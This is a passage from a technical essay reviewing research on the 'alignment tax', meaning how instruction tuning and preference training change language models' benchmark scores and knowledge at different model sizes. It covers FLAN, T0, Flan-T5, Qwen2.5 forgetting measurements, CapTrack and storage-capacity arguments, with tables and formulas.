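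The 1.3B result weakens the case for a threshold at 8B or higher but does not refute it, because the untuned model was at chance on MMLU and its tuning, unlike FLAN's, did not hold out whole clusters. The loss on BBH is hard to attribute to size alone, since the researchers reused the settings from the 30B model.

### Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM

Google's later work lowered the apparent threshold much further. In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, Chung and colleagues (2022) tuned T5 and PaLM models on 1,836 tasks and reported gains at sizes from 80 million to 540 billion parameters. The models that improved included an 8B PaLM, which is decoder-only and the same size as the largest FLAN model that got worse.

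Iyer and colleagues list scores before and after tuning for three of these models beside their own:

| Model | Size | MMLU, five-shot | Tax | BBH, three-shot | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 1.3B | 25.9 to 29.5 | −3.6 | 27.9 to 26.5 | 1.4 |
| OPT | 30B | 26.1 to 43.2 | −17.1 | 28.4 to 30.9 | −2.5 |
| OPT | 175B | 34.2 to 47.1 | −12.9 | 30.2 to 35.7 | −5.5 |
| T5 | 11B | 25.9 to 54.9 | −29.0 | 29.5 to 45.3 | −15.8 |
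| PaLM | 62B | 55.1 to 59.6 | −4.5 | 37.4 to 47.5 | −10.1 |
| PaLM | 540B | 71.3 to 73.5 | −2.2 | 49.1 to 57.9 | −8.8 |

Across model families, a larger model does not always get a larger bonus. T5 gained the most on both tests, and after tuning it outscored an OPT model 16 times its size. Within OPT, the BBH result improves steadily with size, from a small tax to a bonus of 5.5 points, but within PaLM the bonus shrinks from 62B to 540B on both tests.

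The bonus shrinks in PaLM probably for the same reason it vanishes on sentiment classification in InstructGPT: the larger base model already did well without tuning. Untuned T5 was near chance on MMLU, while the untuned 540B PaLM answered 71% of the questions correctly. How the bonus changes with size therefore depends partly on how easily each base model can use its knowledge before tuning.

### More tasks in small models

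If a small model could learn only so many tasks before its general ability suffered, adding tasks should eventually lower its held-out scores. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned five sizes of T5, from T5-Small (about 80 million parameters) to the 11B model, on random subsets of tasks. The subsets started at 8 tasks and doubled or tripled in size up to the full collection of 1,836. Every subset included the same eight held-in tasks (tasks used in training), and MMLU was the held-out test.

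Held-in scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and declined less. Held-out scores rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the number of tasks. Only T5-Small reached its best held-out score before the full 1,836 tasks. T5-Base, the next size up at roughly 250 million parameters, was still improving at that point.

Scale plays a role here, since T5-Small, the smallest model, was the first to stop benefiting from more tasks, and smaller models had more trouble maintaining their performance on tasks they had trained on. But T5-Small's early peak doesn't mean that tuning left it worse than its base version. FLAN's 8B model got worse after tuning on 40 tasks, while a T5 model about a thirtieth of its size was still improving after more than 1,800.

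### What differed between the recipes

| | FLAN size experiment | T0 | OPT-IML-Max | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning tasks | about 40 | 39 | 1,991 | 1,836 |
| Design | decoder-only | encoder-decoder | decoder-only | encoder-decoder |
| Pretraining tokens | 2.49 trillion (137B model) | 1.1 trillion | 180 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| Smallest size with a reported gain | 68B | 3B | 1.3B (on two of three tests) | 80M |

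The number of tasks can't explain why T0 gained and FLAN's small models lost, because both used about 40 tasks. The amount of pretraining text doesn't explain it either. OPT had by far the least, yet its 1.3B model gained on two tests. FLAN's small models lost even though they had the most, if they were pretrained on the same text as the largest FLAN model.

Sanh and colleagues proposed that their prompts were more varied in length and style. This can be partly tested with an 11B model they trained on only one prompt per dataset. It averaged 55.9%, compared with 60.8% for the main model and 43.0% for the untuned one, so about three quarters of the gain remained with a single prompt. Wei and colleagues found that extra templates made almost no difference to their 137B model. Varied prompts seem to help, but they are unlikely to turn a loss into a gain of that size.

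Sanh and colleagues also suggested the model's design as an explanation. T5 is an encoder-decoder, in which one part of the network reads the whole input and another writes the answer. In pretraining it learned to fill in missing stretches of text and then, for a shorter period, to continue text. They argued that learning to fill gaps prepares a model much better for later tuning. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that fits this idea, in which tuning BART, an encoder-decoder with 140 million parameters, improved its few-shot performance on unseen tasks.

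The design also affects the score before tuning, which may matter just as much. On Lambada, the untuned 11B T5 scored 6.2%, while a GPT-3 of similar size scored 72.5%. GPT-3 had probably seen many of the test passages in training, so the true gap is probably smaller. A model this bad at continuing text will look weak on most tests that use text prompts, and nearly any tuning will improve it. The decoder-only PaLM is therefore important evidence, because its gain at 8B shows that tuning can help a model of that size without an encoder-decoder design.

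The training also differed far more than the task counts suggest. FLAN was tuned for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 250 million tokens. The main T0 run covered roughly 25 billion, judging by its share of the project's computing time, and its learning rate was over 30 times higher. This difference in training is at least as large as any other between the two studies, but its effect is unknown because no one has published a version of FLAN's 8B experiment with T0's settings.

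### A threshold for each recipe

The cleanest evidence on the recipe comes from experiments that hold the model fixed. Longpre and colleagues tuned the same 3B T5 on several collections, and then removed parts of their own method one at a time. MMLU scores were as follows:

| Tuning of the 3B T5 | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 35.6 | 31.1 |
| FLAN's 2021 data | 41.4 | 34.8 |
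| An expanded version of T0's data | 46.1 | 34.1 |
| Flan 2022, full method | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| Flan 2022 without few-shot examples in training | 47.3 | 38.7 |
| Flan 2022 without reversed tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 |
| Flan 2022 without balancing of sources | 45.4 | 45.8 |

Longpre and colleagues found that mixing training prompts that include examples with prompts that don't improved scores on both kinds. They had expected a trade-off between the two, especially in small models.

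Changing only the tuning raised the few-shot score from 31.1 to 52.4, a difference of 21 points. The tuned OPT models differ by less than 18 points between 1.3B and 175B. At these sizes, the choice of tuning data and format can affect the score more than a hundredfold increase in parameters.

FLAN's own 2021 data also took the 3B model well above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. So FLAN's data doesn't necessarily harm a model of this size, and the losses in the original experiment must have depended on something else, such as the base models, the training settings or the tests. One especially important difference is that the FLAN size experiment held out multiple-choice science exams much like MMLU, which the full 2021 collection includes. The later studies therefore tested whether small models could answer new questions in a format similar to ones they had practised, which is an easier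 kind of generalization.

The evidence therefore rules out a universal threshold near 10 billion parameters below which instruction tuning doesn't help, and probably rules out one anywhere above 100 million. Smaller models may still benefit less from the same tuning, as FLAN's models, OPT's results on BBH and T5-Small's early peak all suggest. A direct test would take FLAN's original 8B base model, tune it with the 2022 method, and evaluate it on whole clusters of held-out tasks, using the best available prompts for both versions.

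Even a clear bonus in that test would apply to only part of alignment. The tuning in all these studies consisted mostly of academic tasks with known answers, so it was much closer to practice for the benchmarks than RLHF is. Longpre and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, unlike training on human feedback, can improve open-ended answers without reducing performance on traditional language tasks. A small model that gains from instruction tuning may still lose capability when its developer trains it to refuse harmful requests.

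## What current model families show

The models in the studies above date from 2022 or earlier. Since then, Alibaba, Meta and Google have published both base and post-trained versions of many models, so outsiders can measure what models lose in post-training. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family of 2024, post-training erased less of the larger models' existing knowledge, but it did not improve their average scores more than those of the smaller models. A study of seven mostly newer models found no consistent relation between a model's size and how much it lost.

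### Flips that cancel in an average

A model's average score can stay level while many of its answers change. If post-training makes a model lose 9 correct answers on a 100-question test and gain 9 others, its alignment tax is zero, but someone who relied on one of the lost answers is still worse off. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) argues that pieces of knowledge aren't interchangeable, since knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

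They therefore compared models question by question. Let $a_i^{\text{pre}}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly before a stage of training and 0 if it doesn't, and let $a_i^{\text{post}}$ be the same for the model afterwards. Over $N$ questions, forgetting is the share of answers that flip from right to wrong, and backward transfer is the share that flip from wrong to right:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=0\} \qquad BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}$$

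Questions that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, don't affect the change in its score. The alignment tax on the test is therefore $T = F - BT$.

On multiple-choice tests some flips are luck, because a model can guess right once and wrong the next time. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assumed that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the $k$ options. If its accuracy is $\bar a$, lucky guesses then make up $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$ of all questions. They multiplied the share of lucky guesses before training by the share of wrong answers after it, and subtracted the product from the raw figure:

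$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\!\left(F - \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}),\ 0\right)$$

The correction for backward transfer is the same for both measures, so the difference between the corrected measures is still the tax, unless one of them reaches the floor of zero.

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answer becomes right, so raw forgetting is 10%. Before training, 20% of the answers were wrong, which implies that another 20/3, or about 6.7%, were lucky guesses. Multiplying 6.7% by the 30% of answers that are wrong after training gives 2%, so corrected forgetting is 8%. Harmon and colleagues give about 6% for the same example, which doesn't follow from their formula. Excluding lucky guesses, the model knew about 73% of the answers before training, which is the most it could have forgotten.

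The correction probably removes too little. If a model knew the same 73.3% of the answers before and after training and guessed afresh on the other 26.7% each time, luck alone would turn 5% of its answers from right to wrong (26.7% × ¼ × ¾). The formula would subtract only 1.3 points of that, so the other 3.7 would count as forgetting even though the model had forgotten nothing.

Real models seem to repeat their guesses more than this. Harmon and colleagues believed that INTELLECT-2, a 32B model, had hardly been changed by its training. It showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer, which gives a rough idea of the noise at that size. In the 2026 version of the paper, they also tried counting only questions on which two runs of the same model agreed, and the overall trends stayed the same.

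### Instruction tuning from 3 to 32 billion parameters

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 pairs of models on 12 public benchmarks, divided into nearly 100 subjects. For instruction tuning, they tested four sizes of Qwen2.5, four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder (a version Alibaba trained further on code before tuning) and Meta's Llama 3.1 at 8B. They tested each model in roughly the way that suits it, giving base models worked examples that taught the format and tuned models only an instruction to reason step by step.

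In the table below, "known before" is the base model's score after removing lucky guesses. The last two columns show forgetting as a share of what was known before and backward transfer as a share of what was not.

| Model | Known before | Forgetting | Backward transfer | Tax | Share of known answers lost | Share of unknown answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.2 | 8.5 | 10.5 | −2.0 | 17% | 21% |
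| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 | −2.8 | 14% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 8.0 | 8.9 | −0.9 | 11% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 | −1.5 | 9% | 30% |
| Coder 3B | 48.2 | 13.0 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 27% | 14% |
| Coder 7B | 57.6 | 10.9 | 9.3 | 1.6 | 19% | 22% |
| Coder 14B | 66.2 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 0.3 | 13% | 25% |
| Coder 32B | 72.2 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 12% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 | −0.6 | 20% | 25% |

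Forgetting falls with size in both Qwen families, and the share of known answers lost falls by about half. In the general models, forgetting falls by only 1.8 points, and guessing may explain some of that, since a model that knows more answers has fewer to guess. The 4.6-point fall in the Coder models is harder to explain by guessing.

The tax follows the expected trend only in the Coder models, where it drops from 5.6 points to less than one. All four general models had a bonus, but it was lower in the two larger models than in the two smaller ones. The general models' average scores alone therefore show no advantage in scale, although the larger models retained more of their knowledge. The bonus at 3B is further evidence against a threshold near 10 billion parameters.

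*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* contradicts itself about how backward transfer changes with model size. Its discussion of instruction tuning states that larger models have more, while the figure caption and the summary of findings state that they have less. Both claims remain in the 2026 version, and the project website also reports a decrease. In the tables, backward transfer rises from 3B to 7B in both Qwen families and then mostly falls, ending close to where it started in the Coder models and lower in the general ones.

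The contradiction may come from two ways of counting. The formula divides by all questions, so a larger model can score lower because it has fewer wrong answers left to correct. But Harmon and colleagues also describe the measure as the fraction of previously unsolved questions that the model now solves. That fraction rises with each increase in model size in both families, as the last column of the table shows.

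The averages also conceal large differences between subjects. This is the tax for the general Qwen2.5 models, calculated from the corrected measures:

| Category | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −11.2 | −14.8 | −11.6 | −11.4 |
| Science and technology | −4.9 | −6.5 | −5.9 | −5.1 |
| Common sense | −3.8 | −12.1 | −4.8 | −3.8 |
| Logic | 0.7 | −6.2 | −7.8 | −4.4 |
| Liberal arts | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
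| Language | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Knowledge | −6.5 | 7.5 | 18.3 | 7.6 |
| Culture | 3.8 | 11.3 | 8.7 | 12.2 |

On culture and knowledge, the three larger models had a substantially higher tax than the 3B model. In the Coder family, the culture tax was similarly higher at 32B (16.4 points) than at 3B (10.2 points). However, both categories are small and rather odd. "Culture" consists of two tasks, judging statements about sport and recommending films, while "knowledge" combines general facts with a reading test and counting objects. These results don't prove that large models lose more world knowledge, but they do show that the tax doesn't fall with size on every kind of test.

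Some of the mathematics bonus probably comes from the tuned models being able to write out their steps. Most of the questions in that category come from MMLU, on which the base models had to answer directly while the tuned models could work through the problem first. Many base models can also work through problems in steps if prompted to.

### When the training data matters more than size

The Qwen comparison uses models as Alibaba released them, so the training recipe could have differed between sizes. The s1.1 models come closer to a controlled test. They are the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models at 7B, 14B and 32B, further trained on a small dataset of written-out reasoning. Forgetting fell steadily with size, from 7.7% to 5.3% to 3.9%, but this training taught reasoning and had little to do with alignment.

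The pattern does not hold with larger datasets. Among models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, forgetting ranged from 8.4% in OpenThinker3, whose training covered several fields, to 28.8% in OpenMath2, which specialised in mathematics. That 20-point gap is far wider than the one between the smallest and largest Qwen models. The models also started from different families, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the training data. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results, though a broader mix of training data seemed to reduce forgetting.

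Some of the measured forgetting was a failure to answer in the expected format. Models trained on code sometimes gave a number instead of the required letter, or put the right answer inside a Python program. For the 2026 version, Harmon and colleagues had another language model pick out the answers. This made the worst outlier less extreme, but the trends remained.

The type of training may also matter. *Retaining by Doing* reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training in both Llama and Qwen models, with the same or better performance on the new task. Harmon and colleagues saw no systematic difference between the two types of training, but they compared finished models that also differed in their data. If *Retaining by Doing* is right, a developer who used more reinforcement learning on its larger models could see less forgetting in them even if size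 itself had no effect.

The older *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite trend. When the researchers trained models on new tasks one after another, forgetting got worse as model size increased from 1 to 7 billion parameters. They suggested that the larger models started with higher scores and so had more to lose. InstructGPT's losses on SQuAD followed the same pattern.

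But having more to lose can't be the whole explanation, because the 32B Qwen2.5 model contained far more knowledge than the 3B one and still forgot less. The training was probably the more important difference. Training on a series of narrow tasks gives a model little training on anything else, whereas commercial instruction tuning covers many kinds of request at once. Luo and colleagues' own results hint at this, since Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA with varied instruction tuning, forgot less under further training than LLaMA itself.

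### CapTrack and the further training of finished models

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a company adapts a finished model to its own field. It used Qwen 3 models of 4B, 14B and 80B, Llama models of 8B and 70B, and Gemma 3 models of 4B and 12B. Each model made one pass through 60,000 instruction examples, half of them legal or medical, through 126,000 preference comparisons, 40% of them from the same field, or through both. The preference stage used DPO.

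The CapTrack test suite draws on 28 benchmarks. It covers what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default (such as how long its answers are and when it refuses), and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. Results are percentage changes from the starting model's score, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as −10%.

After training on legal data, the 80B Qwen model's score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.7% on a test of following instructions, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%. A developer who checked only the first two scores would have missed this decline.

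Thede and colleagues concluded that forgetting didn't depend consistently on model size. The only clear trend they named was in citing sources, where smaller models lost more. However, their detailed results lean further towards an advantage for large models than this suggests:

| Losses mainly in smaller models | No consistent relation with size |
|---|---|
| Citing sources | Reasoning |
| Mathematics | Programming |
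| Covering the needed information in an answer | Performance in other languages |
| Keeping to a required output format | Refusing unsafe requests |
| Attempting requests that leave out details | Following instructions |

The study reported no ability on which larger models consistently lost more, but it covered only seven models from three families, so the effects of size and family are hard to separate. On requests with missing details, the performance of Gemma models fell by 54.9% after instruction tuning and that of Llama models by 17.5%, while Qwen models were unaffected. The study included no large Gemma model, so the finding that large models avoid this loss is based mostly on one 70B Llama model.

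The 80B Qwen is also an awkward test of size because it is a mixture-of-experts model, with about 3 billion parameters active for each token (the "A3B" in its full name). It has fewer active parameters than the 4B models.

The training method had a much clearer effect than model size. In a comparison with matched training conditions, instruction tuning lowered scores by an average of 12.66%, and DPO by 2.71%. Running DPO after instruction tuning also recovered some of the lost performance. For example, the Llama models' drop in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%.

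### How far the two studies conflict

Both studies use the word "forgetting", but they measure different things.

| | Harmon and colleagues (instruction tuning) | Thede and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Base model | Model that its developer had already post-trained |
| Training | The developer's own, as released | The same settings for every model |
| "Forgetting" | Share of questions that flip from right to wrong | Net percentage change in a score |
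| Tests | Mostly knowledge and reasoning, in English | Also other languages, refusals, style and formats |

CapTrack's measure lets gains on some questions offset losses on others, so it is closer to the alignment tax than to forgetting in Harmon and colleagues' sense. On that net measure, the general Qwen2.5 models showed no benefit from size either. The two studies therefore agree more closely than their summaries suggest. Larger models might well change fewer answers from right to wrong in CapTrack too, but we can't tell from its published averages.

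A more serious obstacle is that CapTrack started with aligned models rather than base models. After DPO on legal data, the Llama models' score for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1%. This training removed some alignment, so the losses that came with it can't be the result of adding alignment. CapTrack measures what an aligned model loses when it is specialised, and those losses could vary with model size differently from the losses caused by aligning a base model.

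The losses probably don't come mainly from the legal and medical content. Thede and colleagues repeated the experiment on their medium-sized models with Tulu 3, a general collection of post-training data, and the losses were no smaller overall. Further tuning can evidently damage a finished model even when the data is broad. That makes CapTrack relevant to alignment updates, which developers also apply to models that already work well.

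Harmon and colleagues' Qwen2.5 results have no multilingual category, so they would not show a loss in the released models similar to the 16.4% fall in other languages.

### Alignment mixed with mathematics and code

Even a perfect comparison of a base model with its released version would no longer isolate the alignment tax. Harmon and colleagues describe current post-training as a series of steps that add coding, mathematics, tool use and safety, sometimes with as much data as early pretraining.

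Ignoring interactions between the steps, the measured tax is

$$T_{\text{measured}} = T_{\text{alignment}} - G_{\text{practice}}$$

where $G_{\text{practice}}$ is the gain from training on mathematics, code and similar tasks. Suppose alignment costs 3 points on a mathematics test at every size, and practice adds 5 points to a small model and 15 to a large one. The measured tax would be −2 for the small model and −12 for the large. It would look as though alignment became more beneficial with scale, when its cost hadn't changed at all.

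Two models built from the same 32B Qwen2.5 base, the ordinary instruction-tuned version and QwQ-32B, show how large the practice term can be. Alibaba trained QwQ-32B to reason at length. On free-form mathematics problems, backward transfer was 18.6% for the instruction-tuned model and 54.8% for QwQ. Averaged over the other categories, the tax was −1.5 points for the instruction-tuned model and −4.9 for QwQ. Since the models share a base and size, the difference must come from the training, and there is no reason to credit it to better alignment.

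Forgetting isn't specific to alignment either. When Alibaba turned the Qwen2.5 base models into Coder base models, it continued pretraining on code, with no alignment stage. Harmon and colleagues measured the forgetting from that step alone:

| Forgetting | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | 6.8 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Instruction tuning of the general models | 8.5 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

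At 14B the two figures are identical, and at 32B they differ by less than the noise. Any large amount of further training seems to make a model lose the ability to answer some questions it could answer before. If a released model can no longer answer 7% of the questions on a test, that figure alone can't show whether training on harmful requests or training on Python caused the loss.

These comparisons also leave out what the alignment training achieved. Harmon and colleagues didn't run safety tests on base models, because the worked examples needed to get usable answers from a base model would also influence how safely it behaved. That choice is reasonable, but it means their results don't show whether the 3B and 32B models ended up equally safe.

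To isolate the alignment tax today, a developer would have to train two copies of each base model on the same mathematics, code and tool-use data, and add alignment data for only one of them. Once the aligned copies were equally safe at every size, the developer would compare each with the copy trained without alignment data. Comparing results question by question would show losses that averages hide, including any reasoning lost to refusal training. Accuracy scores would still not measure changes in calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right) or in the variety of its answers. Outsiders who have only a base model and its finished version can't reconstruct this experiment, because the developer would have to train the other copy specially.

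## Spare capacity as an explanation

One proposed explanation for the alignment tax in small models is that they lack spare capacity. Wei and colleagues suggested that the tuning tasks might fill the entire capacity of the smaller FLAN models, while larger models would have enough left to learn how to follow instructions in general. They ran no experiment to test this.

Spelled out as an account of the alignment tax, the argument has four steps:

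1. A network of a given size can store only a limited amount of information.
2. Pretraining fills a small network but leaves room in a large one.
3. Alignment training adds enough information to need much of that room.
4. In a small network, the new information therefore displaces old abilities.

Experiments support the first step. The second is doubtful, and simple arithmetic counts heavily against the third, at least for preference training.

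### How much a network can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies to measure how much information language models store. They gave each imaginary person a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, turned these details into English sentences, and trained models on them from scratch. They counted information in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one of the 200 possible birth cities takes about 7.6 bits. Because the details were random, a model's accuracy showed the minimum amount of information it had stored. The models held about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100.

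Later estimates are higher. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models could memorize at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits. The calculations below use 2 bits, which favors the capacity argument because it assumes that models can store less.

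Allen-Zhu and Li also found that mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than ordinary models of the same total size, although they used 8.8% of their parameters at a time. If total size determines capacity, the 80B Qwen model in CapTrack had the most of the seven models tested, yet training on legal data still damaged its performance in other languages.

The second step of the argument holds only if large models have space left after pretraining, but they are trained on far more text than they can store. The 137B base model behind FLAN was trained on 2.49 trillion tokens. Assuming each token carries 3 bits that a good model couldn't have predicted, the text contains about 7.5 trillion bits, or 27 times what the model could hold. For an 8B model trained on the same text, it would be about 470 times. Many of those bits are details that appear too rarely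 for a model to retain, so neither model was necessarily full, though even the large one had plenty of material to store.

A full network can also free up capacity without losing abilities. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorized individual passages until they reached their limit, then began to replace that detail with general patterns.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) tested how much a small network can still memorize after pretraining. The researchers pretrained a model with 2.2 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then trained all its weights on random tokens. It stored 3.95 bits of the new data per parameter, about as much as a model trained from scratch. Earlier learning evidently doesn't block new learning, even in a network this small. However, the random data probably overwrote much of what the model knew about Wikipedia,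 so the result is compatible with new learning displacing old knowledge when the new data is large enough.

A large model's losses might also be less noticeable. Its extra capacity presumably holds rarer facts, and losing a few of those would seldom change a benchmark score.

### How much preference training adds

Judging which of two answers is better provides at most one bit of information, and less if the model could already predict the judgement. Bai and colleagues based most of their results on about 140,000 comparisons, so people's judgements supplied at most 140,000 bits. That is 0.5% of what their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, could store, and 0.007% of what a model with 1 billion parameters could store. Displacing 0.5% of a model's knowledge would not explain a severe tax.

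The calculation leaves out information the preference model gained before it was trained on Bai and colleagues' own comparisons. They started with a pretrained language model and trained it first on other comparisons, and its scores could pass some of that information to the model being trained with RLHF. RLHF stayed reliable for about 150,000 training samples, after which preference models trained on separate halves of the data began to disagree. If each of those samples added 10 bits, which is probably generous, the total would be 1.5 million bits, or about 6% of the smallest model's capacity and less than 0.1% of a 1B model's.

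The context distillation that came before RLHF is a more serious omission, because it trained the smaller models on the 52B model's probabilities, which carry much more information than a preference does. The tax that Bai and colleagues reported includes any damage from this step.

Tan and colleagues taught a 0.5B Qwen model three-digit addition with supervised training and, separately, with GRPO, using the same 2,000 problems. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and rewards the correct ones. Both versions of the model reached about 94% accuracy on new problems, but the supervised version stored about 193 bits of information specific to the training problems, and the GRPO version about 57.

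The gap was wider for information the model couldn't have guessed. When the researchers planted random two-digit codes in the training data, supervised training stored 92% of their content and GRPO stored none. The model rarely produced the right code by chance, so it rarely received a reward. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens answers a model already gives, which takes little storage.

If the capacity argument is right, reinforcement learning should therefore do little damage, especially in large models. InstructGPT's results contradict this, because the 175B model lost the most on both reading tests when trained with RLHF alone. It had by far the most spare capacity of the three sizes.

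### How much FLAN's answers add

Supervised answers can contain far more than one bit of information, so FLAN is a better case for the argument. Wei and colleagues used at most 30,000 examples from each dataset, so the size experiment, with about 40 datasets, had at most about 1.2 million answers. Many were choices from a short list, while others were passages of up to 256 tokens.

The table shows how much of each model's storage capacity the answers would fill under three assumptions. The last row is an upper limit because it counts all 246 million tokens processed in tuning as new answer text, although many were part of the questions.

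| Assumed content of the answers | Total bits | 422M model | 2B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice from four options (2 bits each) | 2.4 million | 0.3% | 0.06% | 0.015% |
| 50 tokens each, at 3 bits per token | 180 million | 21% | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Every token processed, at 3 bits per token | 737 million | 87% | 18% | 4.6% |

Even the upper limit is less than 5% of the 8B model's storage capacity, yet that model got worse. Capacity could conceivably matter for the 422-million-parameter model, but only if it memorized nearly all of the tuning data. That is unlikely, because the tuning run allowed only about 200 tokens of training per example, enough to show a typical example once or a few times. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the model retained only 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in a random eight-digit number that appeared once in the data and was therefore shown to it three times.

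Results from T5 models support the same conclusion, since one with roughly 250 million parameters was still improving on held-out questions after training on more than 1,800 tasks. The simple storage argument therefore fails for FLAN at 8B and probably fails for its smaller models too.

### Larger models need a simpler change

A subtler version of the argument is that a model that already has most of an ability may need only a small, simple change to use it on request, while a weaker model needs a larger and more complicated one.

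Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found a way to measure this. Ordinary tuning adjusts all $D$ parameters of a model separately. They trained only a short list of $d$ numbers, which a fixed random projection $P$ converted into changes to all the parameters:

$$\theta^D = \theta_0^D + P(\theta^d)$$

$\theta_0^D$ stands for the pretrained parameters and $\theta^d$ for the short list. If $d$ is 1, training can only move the model along one random line in parameter space, and each additional number in the list adds another direction. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of the score from ordinary tuning. For example, if ordinary tuning gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%.

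The table gives the intrinsic dimension of two tasks for BERT and RoBERTa, two older families of language models. The large version of each has about three times as many parameters as the base version.

| Model | Recognizing paraphrases | Recognizing duplicate questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

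Aghajanyan and colleagues saw the same trend across a wider set of models. They didn't have the resources to train one design at many sizes, so differences in pretraining may account for part of the trend. They did train one RoBERTa-Base from scratch, and its intrinsic dimension on six tasks kept falling as pretraining went on. If pretraining used up capacity that new tasks need, the intrinsic dimension should have risen.

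Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, found a similar pattern within a single model family. They used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen2.5 models at mathematics while training very few parameters. Training just 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised the 7B model's accuracy on school word problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 parameters reached only 83%.

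Smaller models improved less from such tiny updates. On six mathematics tests, training 13 numbers gave the 7B model about two thirds of the improvement from full training, while training 16 numbers gave the 3B model less than a third. Morris and colleagues suggest that the larger model already had the mathematical knowledge and only had to change its style, such as by writing longer solutions. They tested only mathematics, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers.

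These results support an advantage for large models, but they don't measure the alignment tax, because neither study tested whether the models lost old abilities. A change that takes 13 numbers to describe can still alter a large share of a network's weights, and ordinary training doesn't necessarily find the simplest change.

### Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage

The damage also depends on how sensitive the network is to change. Springer, Goyal and colleagues studied this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), using OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model. They took copies saved at different points in pretraining, up to 3 trillion tokens, and tuned each on the preferred replies in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each copy they chose the learning rate (the size of the training steps) that gave the best instruction following.

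Before tuning, the model kept improving as it was pretrained on more text. After tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several tests of reasoning and knowledge. It did no better than a copy with half as much pretraining. The tax grew because the score before tuning rose while the score after tuning fell. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, which is too strong a term for a loss of two or three percent.

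No such decline appeared in a 7B OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This may not mean that larger models are more resistant to it, because the 7B model had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the 1B model. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2.5 trillion tokens, and the 7B model would have needed about 17.5 trillion to reach the same number of tokens per parameter.

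This matters for small models because developers often train them on far more text than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that uses training compute most efficiently. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900. When a developer trains every model in a family on the same text, the smallest has the most tokens per parameter. If FLAN's base models were trained this way, the ratio was about 5,900 at 422 million parameters, 310 at 8 billion and 18 at 137 billion. An apparent effect of size could then be partly due to the ratio.

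Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. Adding random noise of a fixed strength to the weights did more harm the longer a model had trained, and so did tuning with a fixed learning rate. Even when they tuned the 30M model with the best learning rate for the new task, longer pretraining eventually left it worse at predicting ordinary web text on four of the six tuning datasets they plotted.

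They also analyzed a simple two-layer network that learns patterns one at a time, starting with the strongest. If the $n$th pattern has strength $\sigma_n$, the network has width $d$, and the noise has strength $\gamma$, learning that pattern changes the error after noise by at least

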